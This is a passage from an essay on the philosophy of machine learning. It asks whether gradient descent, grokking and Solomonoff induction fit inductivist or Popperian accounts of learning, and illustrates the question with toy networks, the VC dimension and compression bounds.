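A gradient step is an inference by that definition. Given its example and step size, the one-weight network has to move from 1 to 1.4, so the step involves no guessing. The step isn't a deduction either, because its result, y = 1.4x, contradicts the example. Miller can still say that people guessed the procedure, but that guess didn't include the number 3 or the waves that a transformer uses to add modulo 113.

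If "induction" means a rule-bound procedure that takes a machine from cases to a general rule, Gillies is right that it exists. But the success of the programs doesn't settle whether anyone is justified in trusting the result. Hartmann (2004), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications*, made a similar point against a different argument in Gillies's book. Gillies had suggested that the success of Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, supports the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Hartmann replied that researchers adopt such tools because they are easy to use. He compared Gillies's argument to crediting Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics with the theory's success just because the two developed together.

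### Repetition and variation

In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models use what he calls variational induction, which works by changing the circumstances and seeing what happens to the outcome. This differs from the counting that philosophers often picture, in which seeing more white swans gives better evidence that all swans are white. For example, someone in an unfamiliar living room flips one switch at a time to learn which switch controls which light, and would learn little more by flipping the same switch a hundred times.

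Developers of language models seem to value variety over repetition. OpenAI wanted "as large and diverse a dataset as possible" for GPT-2, and developers usually delete repeated sentences. Google researchers found that this makes training faster and the models better. If models learned mainly by counting repetitions, deleting them should make the models worse.

Gradient descent behaves this way even in a tiny network. Suppose a network predicts whether a light is on (1) or off (0) by computing us + vt, where s and t are 1 if the first and second switches are up and 0 if they are down. The weights u and v both start at 0. If every example has both switches up and the light on, the weights rise together and stop at 0.5, and a thousand more such examples don't change them. But after one example with only the first switch up and the light still on, the only weights that fit both kinds of example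 are u = 1 and v = 0. The light is on in both, and only the second switch differs, so the second switch makes no difference.

But gradient descent, unlike Pietsch's method, always produces an answer, even when the evidence hasn't isolated the effect of any one factor. Before the extra example was added, Pietsch's method would have supported no conclusion about either switch, because nobody had moved one without the other. The network still predicted 0.5 for each switch alone. Pietsch's method also requires everything else that might be relevant to stay the same, and two passages of ordinary text rarely differ in just one word. Pietsch accepts that the hard part is to say exactly when such inferences are warranted.

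Finding out what makes a difference is also not the same as finding the rule. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2 and 9 + 6 makes 3, so the second number matters, and so does the first. A memorised list of sums fits those facts as well as addition does. Pietsch describes a language model as an aggregation of a vast number of laws, each connecting some combination of tokens with probabilities for the next one. A memorised list also fits this description, with one law for each pair of numbers.

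Another reason Pietsch calls language models inductive is that their designers assume things about layers and neurons but nothing substantial about language. That is fair for transformers, but the line between assumptions about a network and assumptions about its subject isn't sharp. The network that He and colleagues built to treat 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 alike had a fact about addition in its architecture, but they still trained it by gradient descent.

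### Random starts and calculated steps

Although the starting weights are the best candidates for pure guesses, Pietsch gives them the more modest role of making neurons in the same layer differ. If two of these neurons began with identical weights, gradient descent would change both by the same amounts and they would stay identical. Because the random weights are also small, the network begins by treating all the words before the next one as about equally relevant.

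Nielson and Elton cite research that gives the random starting weights a larger role. According to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", much of training consists of finding a good smaller network already present among those weights. Other researchers found that large random networks contain parts that perform well without their weights being changed. The modular adder studied by He and colleagues also fits this account, since one frequency usually came to dominate each neuron. On this account, training selects among variants produced by chance, much as in biological evolution.

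The steps that follow are less like evolution. Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, and most don't help. A gradient step is the small change that lowers the error fastest. With one weight the difference is slight, because a random change has an even chance of going the right way. With 400,000 weights, a tiny random step still lowers the error about half the time, but when it does, the average reduction is about an eight-hundredth of that from a gradient step of the same length.

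Ordinary gradient descent also doesn't choose between rival sets of weights. It calculates one new set and replaces the old one without checking whether the error has fallen. With a step size of 1.1, the weight in the one-weight network would change from 1 to 5.4, even though this would raise the error from 4 to 5.76.

### What "by any means" leaves out

Nielson and Elton know that gradient descent is not random mutation. They build on Donald Campbell, who extended Popper's account of science to all growth of knowledge. One of Campbell's examples is a paramecium, a single-celled animal, that runs into an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it finds one that is free. It has no offspring while doing this, so inheritance isn't essential. Nielson and Elton drop "blind" from Campbell's phrase "blind variation" because they find it confusing. Their definition covers any process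 that generates variants "by any means" and then narrows them down to the better ones. The process only has to keep the better variants "over time", not every time, so the jump to 5.4 is consistent with the definition.

This definition is broad enough to cover route planners, chess programs and Popper's scientists as well as gradient descent. Nielson and Elton name two methods it excludes. The first is the naïve Bayes classifier, a program that updates probabilities by a fixed formula as data come in. The second is fitting a straight line with the "normal equations", which give the best weights directly.

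For the one-weight network, the normal equations reduce to dividing xy by x², which gives 3. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 also reaches 3 in one step, since 1 − 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Neither method tries out rival weights. Yet on Nielson and Elton's account, gradient descent is evolution and solving the normal equations isn't, even though both use the same example and arrive at the same weight.

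They explain that programmers mostly prefer gradient descent anyway, because the normal equations soon become unmanageable as problems grow, while repeated small corrections still find good approximate answers. This is a real advantage, but only in the amount of computation needed. They also point out that naïve Bayes gets nearly 20 per cent of handwritten digits wrong in a standard test, compared with 0.21 per cent for a deep network. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variation and selection, because the deep network can also represent far more rules.

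The thesis therefore claims little more about training than that it repeatedly corrects errors, which an inductivist can accept. Popper and the inductivists disagreed about whether data can produce new ideas or only eliminate them. If variants may come from anywhere, including a calculation on the data, the thesis is compatible with either view. Nielson and Elton even accept what they call statistical induction, such as estimating from a sample how common white swans are. They deny only that anyone can reason from observed swans to a universal law. They also concede that their two exceptions suggest Campbell was wrong to think that all knowledge comes from variation and selection.

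### Rejecting rules that fit badly

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat each set of weights as a hypothesis. They count the old hypothesis as falsified if and only if the new one has a lower average error on the training examples. They take this from Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's theory and held that scientists reject a theory only when a better one is available. Rejecting a theory in this sense doesn't mean proving it false.

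Training resembles Popper's guessing and testing in several ways. A programmer fixes the architecture in advance, just as an astronomer takes the optics of a telescope for granted while testing a theory about planets. Popper required a reproducible effect before a theory counts as refuted, since a single odd observation may be a mistake. Averaging over thousands of examples offers similar protection. Buchholz and Raidl also list differences. Training uses the same examples over and over, whereas scientists look for new evidence that might refute a theory. Training is also automatic, and it is unclear what would make one set of weights a bolder guess than another.

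In the one-weight network, y = 1.4x replaces y = x, although the example contradicts both. After ten steps the weight is 2.79, and the example still contradicts the hypothesis. Lakatos could accept this, since scientists keep working with theories that conflict with some observation, as astronomers did with Newton's theory, which didn't fully account for the orbit of Mercury. The jump to 5.4 is a bigger problem, because the procedure replaces a hypothesis with a worse one, so by Buchholz and Raidl's own criterion nothing has falsified the one it drops. Steps that raise the average error also occur in real training, because programmers usually calculate each step from a small batch of examples rather than from all of them.

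Pietsch objects that gradient descent slightly alters a model rather than discarding it, and that falsificationism requires bold guesses from a creative mind. Hartmann had made a similar point about estimates. When a doctor revises her estimate of how common a disease is after seeing more cases, she modifies the old figure, and it would be odd to say that it failed a test.

### A rule that no example contradicts

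All these descriptions work fairly well while the network is still making mistakes, but they fail when it keeps changing after it has stopped making mistakes on the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named a dramatic case of this in *Grokking*.

They trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights to divide modulo 97. Dividing x by y here means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. There are 9,312 such questions modulo 97, and the network trained on a random half of them. As in Nanda and colleagues' later experiment, each number was a separate symbol.

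| Training steps | Correct on training questions | Correct on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,000 | nearly all | about 1 per cent, as by chance |
| 100,000 | nearly all | just starting to rise |
| Nearly 1,000,000 | nearly all | nearly all |

The error on the unseen questions, which also reflects how much probability the network gives to each answer, grew between about step 100 and about step 100,000. Anyone who saw only the first tenth of the run would have concluded that further training was making the results worse.

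Such long delays are typical only when there are barely enough examples. With more examples, performance on seen and unseen questions improves more or less together. Power and colleagues measured the effect of the number of examples on a harder task, combining two ways of reordering five objects. When the network saw between 25 and 30 per cent of the questions, taking away one percentage point increased the typical time it took to learn the general rule by 40 to 50 per cent, but hardly changed the time it took to memorise the examples.

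On some tasks, the networks memorised their examples but did not generalise within the allotted number of steps. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this happened even when they were trained on 95 per cent of the table.

At step 1,000, the network trained to divide has in effect a list of correct answers to every example it has seen. No training example contradicts the list, and the network sees no new examples afterward. Yet by the end of the run, a different rule has replaced the list.

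### Why training goes on changing a rule that fits

A penalty on large weights is one possible reason, and the network with the rule y = ux + v shows how it works. Its only example is again x = 1, y = 3. Suppose the weights u and v start at 2 and −1, the step size is 0.1, and the programmer adds 0.01 × (u² + v²) to the error.

| Steps | Prediction for x = 1 (seen) | Prediction for x = 2 (unseen) |
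|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 5.9 |
| 350 | 2.99 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.99 | 4.5 |

The error is large at first, so the network needs only ten steps to fit its example almost perfectly, with a rule close to y = 3x. The penalty then shrinks u, because u is the large weight. This opens a tiny gap between the prediction and the example, and gradient descent closes it by raising both weights. Repeating this lowers u and raises v until both are near 1.5, which takes two thousand steps because the penalty is weak.

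The penalty favours small weights whether or not they match the process that produced the example. If that process follows y = 1.5x + 1.5, the drift towards smaller weights makes the network look as if it suddenly understood something long after it had learned its example. If the process instead triples its input, the same drift turns a nearly correct rule into a wrong one.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay in real networks along related lines. When error is plotted against the overall size of the weights, the curve for training examples typically looks like an L, with low error everywhere above a certain size. The curve for unseen cases looks like a U, with low error only in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples at once but do well on unseen cases only after its weights have shrunk. They used this explanation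 to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in networks trained on arithmetic tables. These results are good evidence that the size of the weights matters.

The penalty can't fully explain why the general rule appears, however, because Power and colleagues' run on division had none. They used a penalty in most of their experiments but left it out of this one to show how late the general rule can appear. In other experiments, a penalty more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other methods they tried. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of zero also helped, but less, so they inferred that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit. Adding random noise during training helped as well.

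Without a penalty, the two-weight network would stay at y = 3x because its error would be zero. But a network that outputs probabilities can rank the right answer first every time and still have some error, because the usual formula gives zero only when the right answer's probability is exactly 1. At a probability of 0.99, the error is about 0.01. Gradient descent can therefore keep changing the weights after the network stops making mistakes, though this doesn't explain why they move towards division.

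Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Jack Miller (not the philosopher), O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, the fitting of straight lines, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to whole curves. They also produced it in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant information to the input. They suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

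### Is a preference for simple rules part of testing?

A falsificationist can welcome that suggestion. Popper advised scientists to prefer simple theories because they are easier to refute, and he never said that refutation alone was enough to pick the next theory. A third measurement can contradict a straight line drawn through two, but a parabola can fit any three, so contradicting it takes a fourth. On this reply, training eliminates rules that produce errors and selects among the rest by simplicity, and grokking is this selection happening after the elimination has finished.

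Buchholz and Raidl defend a version of this. They cite results showing that gradient descent tends towards small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones, and they take small weights to mean a simple rule, because many connections then carry little or nothing. But an explicit penalty combines fit and simplicity into one number, so one can no longer say that a rule was rejected because of the evidence. They conclude that learning with a penalty differs from falsification. Their account could then cover the run on division, which had no penalty, but not the many runs in which Power and colleagues used one. It is odd to separate these runs when their results look so alike.

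Their criterion also has a strange result for the run it covers. Suppose the memorised list gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99, and the rule for division later gives each one 0.999. The average error falls from about 0.01 to about 0.001, so the list counts as falsified, even though it answered every question in the training set correctly. Nothing in that set contradicts the list the way a black swan contradicts "all swans are white".

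Popper's reason for preferring simple theories, that they are easier to refute, doesn't separate the two rules either. The memorising network and the dividing network both answer all 4,656 questions they haven't seen, and each answer could turn out wrong, so the two rules are equally easy to refute. The claim that *some* list of answers is correct is hard to refute, since any data will fit some list. But training doesn't compare claims of that kind, because it moves from one complete set of answers to another.

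Testing the memorised list on the unseen questions would have refuted it at once. Power and colleagues used those questions to draw their curves but kept them out of the training, so failing that test can't be why the network dropped the list.

The falsificationist's reply is consistent, but it relies mostly on simplicity and doesn't explain the success. The drift led to correct answers for division but not, within the steps allowed, for x³ + xy² + y. To explain the difference, one has to say that division is simple in terms of what the network easily computes and the other operation isn't. An inductivist who relies on inductive bias says the same, but Popper is in a weaker position to say it because he denied that simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true.

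Grokking is less of a problem for the other accounts, partly because their claims are weaker. In biology, variants that survive equally well can replace one another by chance, and if there is a penalty on large weights, Nielson and Elton can count small weights as part of what the process selects for. On Pietsch and Gillies's account, the network still goes from half of the table to all of it. But the evidence was the same at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000, so describing its content or variety can't distinguish the two stages.

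### Disputes about words and disputes about the process

Some of this disagreement would remain even with a complete record of every weight at every step. Pietsch says that the network modified its rule when the weight went from 1 to 1.4, while Buchholz and Raidl say that it rejected one rule and adopted another. They would record the same weights, 1, 1.4, 1.72 and so on, and expect the same next weight. Nor would the record settle whether random starting weights count as a "conjecture", or whether a rule-bound step from data to a rule is induction if nobody can justify it. Thornton (2011), in *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, looked to Popper's theory for a general account of learning from data that could do without the word "induction". We can drop the word as long as we still say that the steps depend on the data.

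A programmer can check how the choice of training procedure affects a prediction. Suppose the two-weight network starts at y = 3x, where it fits its example exactly, and three procedures are applied to it separately. The first tries random changes and keeps only those that lower the error. Because the error is already zero, the network never changes, and for x = 2 it always predicts 6. The second also keeps changes that leave the error the same, so it wanders among all the rules that fit, with no tendency to settle on any of them, and could come to predict almost anything for x = 2. The third, gradient descent with a small penalty, moves the network towards y = 1.5x + 1.5, so its prediction ends near 4.5. All three can be called "variation and selection", but that description leaves out the differences that determine the prediction.

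Guessing and testing in Popper's sense does happen around training, in what Nielson and Elton call the outer loop. People propose a step size, a penalty or an architecture, train a network with it, and test the network on questions it has never seen, which can refute their choice. Power and colleagues had to tune the step size this way, because the general rule appeared only within a narrow range, where the largest workable value was no more than about ten times the smallest. Such tests can also mislead programmers, who often stop a run once the error on unseen cases starts to rise. In the run on division, they would have stopped after about a hundred steps and rejected settings that solved the problem when training went on ten thousand times as long.

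## Theories of induction that search over programs

Inductivists and falsificationists both need a preference for simple rules to explain grokking, but that preference explains little until someone defines "simple". In 1964, Ray Solomonoff treated each rule as a computer program and measured its simplicity by the program's length in bits. His prediction method, Solomonoff induction, gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that this method doesn't solve the problem of induction, contrary to a standard textbook's suggestion that it might.

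### Weighing every program

The method predicts the next bit of a sequence of zeros and ones. It needs a universal programming language, meaning one in which people can write any program that any computer could run. A program in this language is itself a string of bits, and no complete program is the beginning of another. The method has three steps:

1. Give every possible program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 3-bit program gets 1/8 and a 4-bit program gets 1/16. This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, and all the weights together add up to at most 1.
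2. Run every program and delete those whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that output a 1 next, and divide by the total weight of all the programs that remain. The result is the probability that the next bit is a 1.

In the oatmeal example, four rules still fitted all the observations after six bowls. Suppose that the programs for these rules are 3, 7, 7 and 9 bits long, and that we ignore longer programs that compute the same rules.

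| Rule | Length in bits | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty when hot | 3 | 1/8 | 87.7% |
| Tasty when hot and dull | 7 | 1/128 | 5.5% |
| Tasty when hot, unless bright and reeking | 7 | 1/128 | 5.5% |
| Tasty when hot, unless bright and odourless | 9 | 1/512 | 1.4% |

The shortest rule gets about 88 per cent of the weight, and the others share the rest. The first and third rules predict that a hot, bright, odourless bowl will taste good, so the method gives that outcome a probability of 93 per cent. If the bowl tastes bad, those two rules are eliminated, leaving "tasty when hot and dull" with 80 per cent of the remaining weight and the last rule with 20 per cent.

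### The guarantee on total error

Suppose a program of N bits produces the data, and someone always predicts the bit favored by the programs with more total weight. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight was at most 1 at the start, so at most 2⁻ᵏ is left after k mistakes. The true program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2⁻ᴺ, so there can be at most N mistakes.

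Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the example of a program that simulates a fluid or generates a film. If the shortest version of the program is N bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N mistakes in predicting its output and gets every later bit right. For a 1,000-bit program that produces a billion bits of data, that means fewer than 1,000 mistakes. Nobody has to know the program or its length beforehand.

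For the many sources of data that involve chance, the guarantee concerns probabilities. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most 0.69 times the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

Sterkenburg also proves a guarantee that holds wherever the data come from. It limits how far the method's total error can exceed that of any one program that makes predictions. The error formula is the logarithmic one used in next-token training, but in base 2. If the program has a starting weight of 1/8, the method gives the data at least an eighth of the probability that the program gives them, so the method's total error can exceed the program's by at most 3 bits, however long the sequence is.

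Neither result solves Hume's problem of induction. The limit on mistakes assumes that a program generated the data, and nature may do things that no program can. The comparison with other programs doesn't need this assumption, but if no program predicts the data well, the method may not either. The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. If emeralds were grue, someone using the method would probably keep predicting green until New Year's Day and only then start making mistakes. Still, the assumption that a program generated the data is far weaker than the assumption that the taste of oatmeal depends on one feature.

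### Changing the programming language

Now suppose that the bowls and the method stay the same, but the language has a short word for "hot and dull" and no word for "hot". The lengths of the first two rules swap, so "tasty when hot and dull" takes 3 bits and "tasty when hot" takes 7. The probability of tasting good falls from 93 to 11 per cent for the hot, bright, odourless bowl and from 89 to 7 per cent for the reeking one.

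Defenders of the method reply with the invariance theorem. A program of fixed length can translate one universal language into another, so changing the language adds at most that many bits to any program, and enough data will outweigh the difference. But this may take more data than anyone has. If the odourless bowl does taste good, "tasty when hot" has 94 per cent of the weight in the original language but is tied with "tasty when hot, unless bright and reeking" in the new one. The two languages agree only after someone has tried the last bowl and there is nothing left to predict.

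Sterkenburg points out that for a sequence chosen in advance, the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, likewise notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the guaranteed limit on error arbitrarily high. Counting bits therefore doesn't avoid Goodman's riddle, since a program for "grue" is short in a language that has the word. One can argue that some languages are more natural than others, but Sterkenburg suspects that such arguments amount to arguments for a particular inductive bias.

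He also doubts that the preference for short programs makes the method reliable. The proofs require only that every program starts with a weight above zero.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) listed 11,250 rules for producing binary sequences and chose 48 as targets. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A predictor that gave more weight to shorter programs got 65 per cent of the bits right. One that gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the 16 bits got 75 per cent. A small transformer, which had no list of rules and trained only on the 16 bits, got 54 per cent, little better than chance. Having the right rule on the list seems to have mattered more than preferring short programs. But the targets came in equal numbers from four families of rules, and a preference for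 short programs would do better if short programs were more common among the targets.

### Finding a program and creating one

The coin program that looked for repeating blocks could never have found the rule for a coin that lands heads only on prime-numbered tosses. Solomonoff's list includes that rule, along with every other rule a computer can follow. Given enough data from such a coin, the method would put nearly all its weight on programs that test for primes, even if nobody had ever written one. But those programs were on the list from the start, and their initial weights didn't depend on any data.

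A critic of induction can say that this method selects programs rather than creating them. The data only eliminate programs and add no new ideas, which is Deutsch's complaint about Bayesian updating. Zenil and colleagues say something similar about a computer that can run only some of the programs. With more time or memory, it may find a better program for the same data, but "no information is created". They also distinguish novelty from knowledge. A machine can easily produce a sentence or a proof that nobody has seen before, but that doesn't make it correct.

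Defining a list of all possible programs doesn't supply the particular program that a search finds. If it did, nobody would ever have created a book, because every book is on the list of all possible strings of letters, which anyone can define in a sentence. Similarly, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, and specifying one of them takes 1,000 bits, as many as writing it out. Defining the list provides none of those bits. The starting weights help to find short programs but don't distinguish between 1,000-bit programs, so the data have to do that.

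Another experiment by Zenil and colleagues shows how much a learner's success depends on the data it receives. Their learner began with eight bits of a sequence and a list of rules, which was the same every time, and received one more bit in each of 14 rounds. When it used its own predictions as the new bits, it ended with exactly the right rule in 2 per cent of cases. When it received true bits from random positions, the figure was 88 per cent. When it could choose to see the bit on which its leading candidate rules' predictions differed most, it always found the right rule.

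This seems to be the better answer to the puzzle about transformers. If a new idea is a rule that nobody had thought of, Solomonoff induction can in theory produce one, as the coin program did. Like that program, it can't go outside its hypothesis space, but its space includes everything a computer could do. Anyone who thinks people are creative in a stronger sense must claim either that some human ideas can't be written as programs or that people have a special way of reaching them.

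The second of these claims is hard to dismiss, because Solomonoff's definition contains no search. It treats all programs as if someone had already run them. A computer that tried a billion billion programs a second would need more than 10²⁷⁵ years to try all those of 1,000 bits. A practical learner needs a way to reach good programs without trying most of the others, such as gradient descent or human guessing. Zenil and colleagues list what can go wrong: the language may have no short program for the right rule, the program may be too long or too slow to reach, several programs may fit equally well, or the search may miss a good one. A theory that assigns weights to a finished list of programs doesn't explain how people come up with ideas, because that is a question about the search.

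### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

Nobody could carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, even with unlimited time, because some programs run forever without producing another bit and no general test can identify all of them. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore use a version that stops each program after a fixed number of steps and limits the lengths of programs and outputs. As these limits rise, its probabilities approach Solomonoff's.

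In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticized the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He argued that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and that a computer should be able to carry out the method. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns to predict. We can build this sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run the predictor to get the probability of a 1, then add the less likely bit, or a 0 if both are equally likely. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. But the predictor never gives the right bit a probability above a half, however many earlier bits it receives.

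A simple predictor estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 by adding one to the number of ones so far and dividing by the number of bits so far plus two. Suppose each bit in a sequence is 1 when this estimate is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It is then 1/2 again, so the third bit is 0. The sequence continues as 010101 forever, a pattern that is easy to recognise.

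Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. The mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous around 1970, showed that the total weight behind any sequence is semi-computable, meaning that running more programs for longer gives estimates that never fall and that approach the true total. Sterkenburg shows that predictions lack this guarantee, because a prediction is one total divided by another. When the estimates of both totals rise, their ratio can go up or down, so a later prediction may be less accurate than an earlier one. Anyone who uses the method must also stop at some point and make a prediction. If they stop according to a rule that a computer can follow, they have a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

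Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. He also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed for defenders of Solomonoff's method. Defenders answer the objection that the method can't be computed by pointing to approximations. Another objection is that its predictions depend on the choice of programming language, and they reply that predictions made with different languages almost certainly converge eventually. But that convergence holds for the ideal method, and two computable approximations may never agree.

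Putnam's argument doesn't show how much a particular machine will miss in practice. The sequence that defeats the simple predictor is a common pattern. For a transformer with billions of weights, the recipe requires running the transformer at every step and choosing the bit to which it assigns a lower probability. The proof gives no reason to expect such a sequence to arise in any other way.

### Popper's falsifiability and Vapnik's capacity

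The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied the more modest problem of when a learner who considers only a certain set of rules can learn from a limited number of examples. Their answer depends on a quantity now called the VC dimension, which measures how much the set of rules can fit.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) defines the VC dimension of a set of rules as the largest number of cases that the set can "shatter". A set shatters some cases if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, at least one rule produces those labels. The eight oatmeal rules that depend on at most one feature can shatter three bowls, of which one is only hot, one is only bright and one only smells. There are eight ways to label these bowls, and each rule produces a different one. Four bowls have 16 possible labellings, too many for eight rules,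 so the VC dimension is 3. The set of all 256 rules shatters all eight bowls, so its VC dimension is 8.

In this model, learning from a limited number of examples is possible if and only if the VC dimension is finite. This resembles Popper's idea of falsifiability. If a set of rules can fit any result, no result could count against it, and a learner gains nothing by finding that one of its rules fits. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) traces the connection to Vapnik in 1995 and to several later philosophers, but argues that other measures relate to falsifiability more directly.

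Popper's measure and the VC dimension can give very different values for the same set of rules. Popper's measure is one less than the smallest number of observations that could refute a theory, and only one set of that size needs to be able to refute it. The VC dimension is one less than the smallest number at which *every* set of cases has some labelling that the rules can't fit. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) compares the two on rules that divide a space in two with a flat boundary, such as a straight line across a page. Three points in a row labelled yes, no and yes refute all such rules, however many dimensions the space has, and no two points can do so. Popper's measure is therefore always 2, while the VC dimension is one more than the number of dimensions, or 1,001 when each case has 1,000 measurements.

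A theory can be open to refutation at every moment and still be useless for learning. The theory that no even number has a certain property, for example, leaves odd numbers completely open. One even number with the property would refute it at any time, but nobody could use the theory to predict whether the next odd number has the property. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses a set of rules of this kind to show that a finite VC dimension is a stronger requirement than falsifiability. Another difference, which Buchholz and Raidl observe, is that the VC dimension belongs to a whole set of rules, while Popper was interested in the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

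The VC dimension does little to explain why large networks generalise. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers memorised the random labels of 1,000 strings. If such a network can memorise any labels for those strings, it shatters them, and its VC dimension is at least 1,000. The theory then gives no useful guarantee for training on 1,000 examples. But a network of the same design can generalise when the labels follow a simple rule. The VC dimension is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

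### Guarantees based on compression

A more useful approach considers the rule that a network has learned instead of all the rules it could have learned. If a program can compress the trained network into a file of C bits, the network is one of at most 2ᶜ possibilities. With few possibilities and many examples, it is unlikely that a bad one fitted the examples by luck. In a simple version, for m independent examples, the following holds with 99 per cent confidence:

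error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on the examples + √((0.69 × C + 4.6) / 2m)

A network that has memorised 1,000 random labels usually can't be compressed to much less than 1,000 bits, because the labels themselves can't be. The last term is then about 0.59. A guarantee that the error rate is below 59 per cent is useless, because guessing by coin toss gives an error rate of 50 per cent. Researchers call such guarantees vacuous. If the network had instead learned a 50-bit rule from the same number of examples, the term would be about 0.14.

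*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first non-vacuous guarantees on how well language models generalize to unseen text, for models with over 800 million weights. The guarantees became stronger as the models grew, because larger models found more compressed descriptions of the data. The paper concludes that large models are not just better at repeating their training text.

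According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), these results applied only to heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The earlier work had counted each document as one example, which left too few examples for better models. The 2024 paper counts tokens instead and obtains guarantees for models with up to 70 billion weights. The formula above shows roughly why this helps. If a model compresses to 10 million bits, the last term is 1.9 with a million documents, which is useless, and 0.06 with a billion tokens. The real proof is harder because the tokens in a document depend on one another.

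Such a guarantee confirms that a model will do nearly as well on new text from the same source as on its training text. It doesn't explain why the model compresses well, because the formula takes the compressed size as an input. For the earlier guarantees, researchers changed the training considerably so that the models would compress enough. Researchers also have to choose a compression method in advance, and the choice of language matters again here.

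### Do transformers approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposed that transformers approximate Solomonoff's method better than any other existing predictor. Mingard and colleagues' work on untrained networks gives this some support, although the networks were not transformers. The probability of a rule roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, as Solomonoff's weights do. Sterkenburg replies that they measured complexity with one particular compression method, so their result identifies a bias towards rules that compress well by that method. He sees no use in calling it a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Parity also counts against the proposal, since transformers struggle to learn it and Solomonoff induction in any ordinary programming language would soon learn it.

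Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They describe a program that reproduces a text from four parts: the weights of a language model, the text as compressed by that model, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. Better models compress text into fewer bits, so training shortens the program, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight.

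The difficulty is that a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each adds over a trillion bits to the program. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the finished model into the universal language, where its length no longer counts. But Sterkenburg points out that a suitable choice of language makes *any* computable predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, even the simple predictor that never learns 010101. The proof therefore doesn't show anything special about transformers. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states that the two methods are not mathematically equivalent in general, and that Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to transformers.

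Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They ran randomly generated programs and used the outputs as training data. In theory, the predictor with the lowest average error on such data is the mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often each comes up. Larger networks did better, and large transformers transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. The large transformers also matched the best possible predictions on one simpler family of random sequences, for which the researchers could calculate those predictions. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to weigh hypotheses when predicting its training data requires it, but weaker evidence about language models, which are trained on text that people wrote for other purposes. The proof that such a network would converge on Solomonoff's predictions also assumes that the network can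 represent them and that training finds them, which the researchers call unrealistic.

Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor can come very close to the ideal on average and still do far worse than it in some worlds. Suppose that a certain opening has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. A predictor that follows the ideal everywhere else, but tosses a coin for the ten million bits after that opening, loses at most a hundredth of a bit on a weighted average over all worlds. In a world where every sequence begins with that opening, it makes ten million useless predictions, while the ideal method might need only a few dozen bits to identify the pattern. Li and Teng think this helps to explain why models can score well on benchmarks and still fail at rare tasks.

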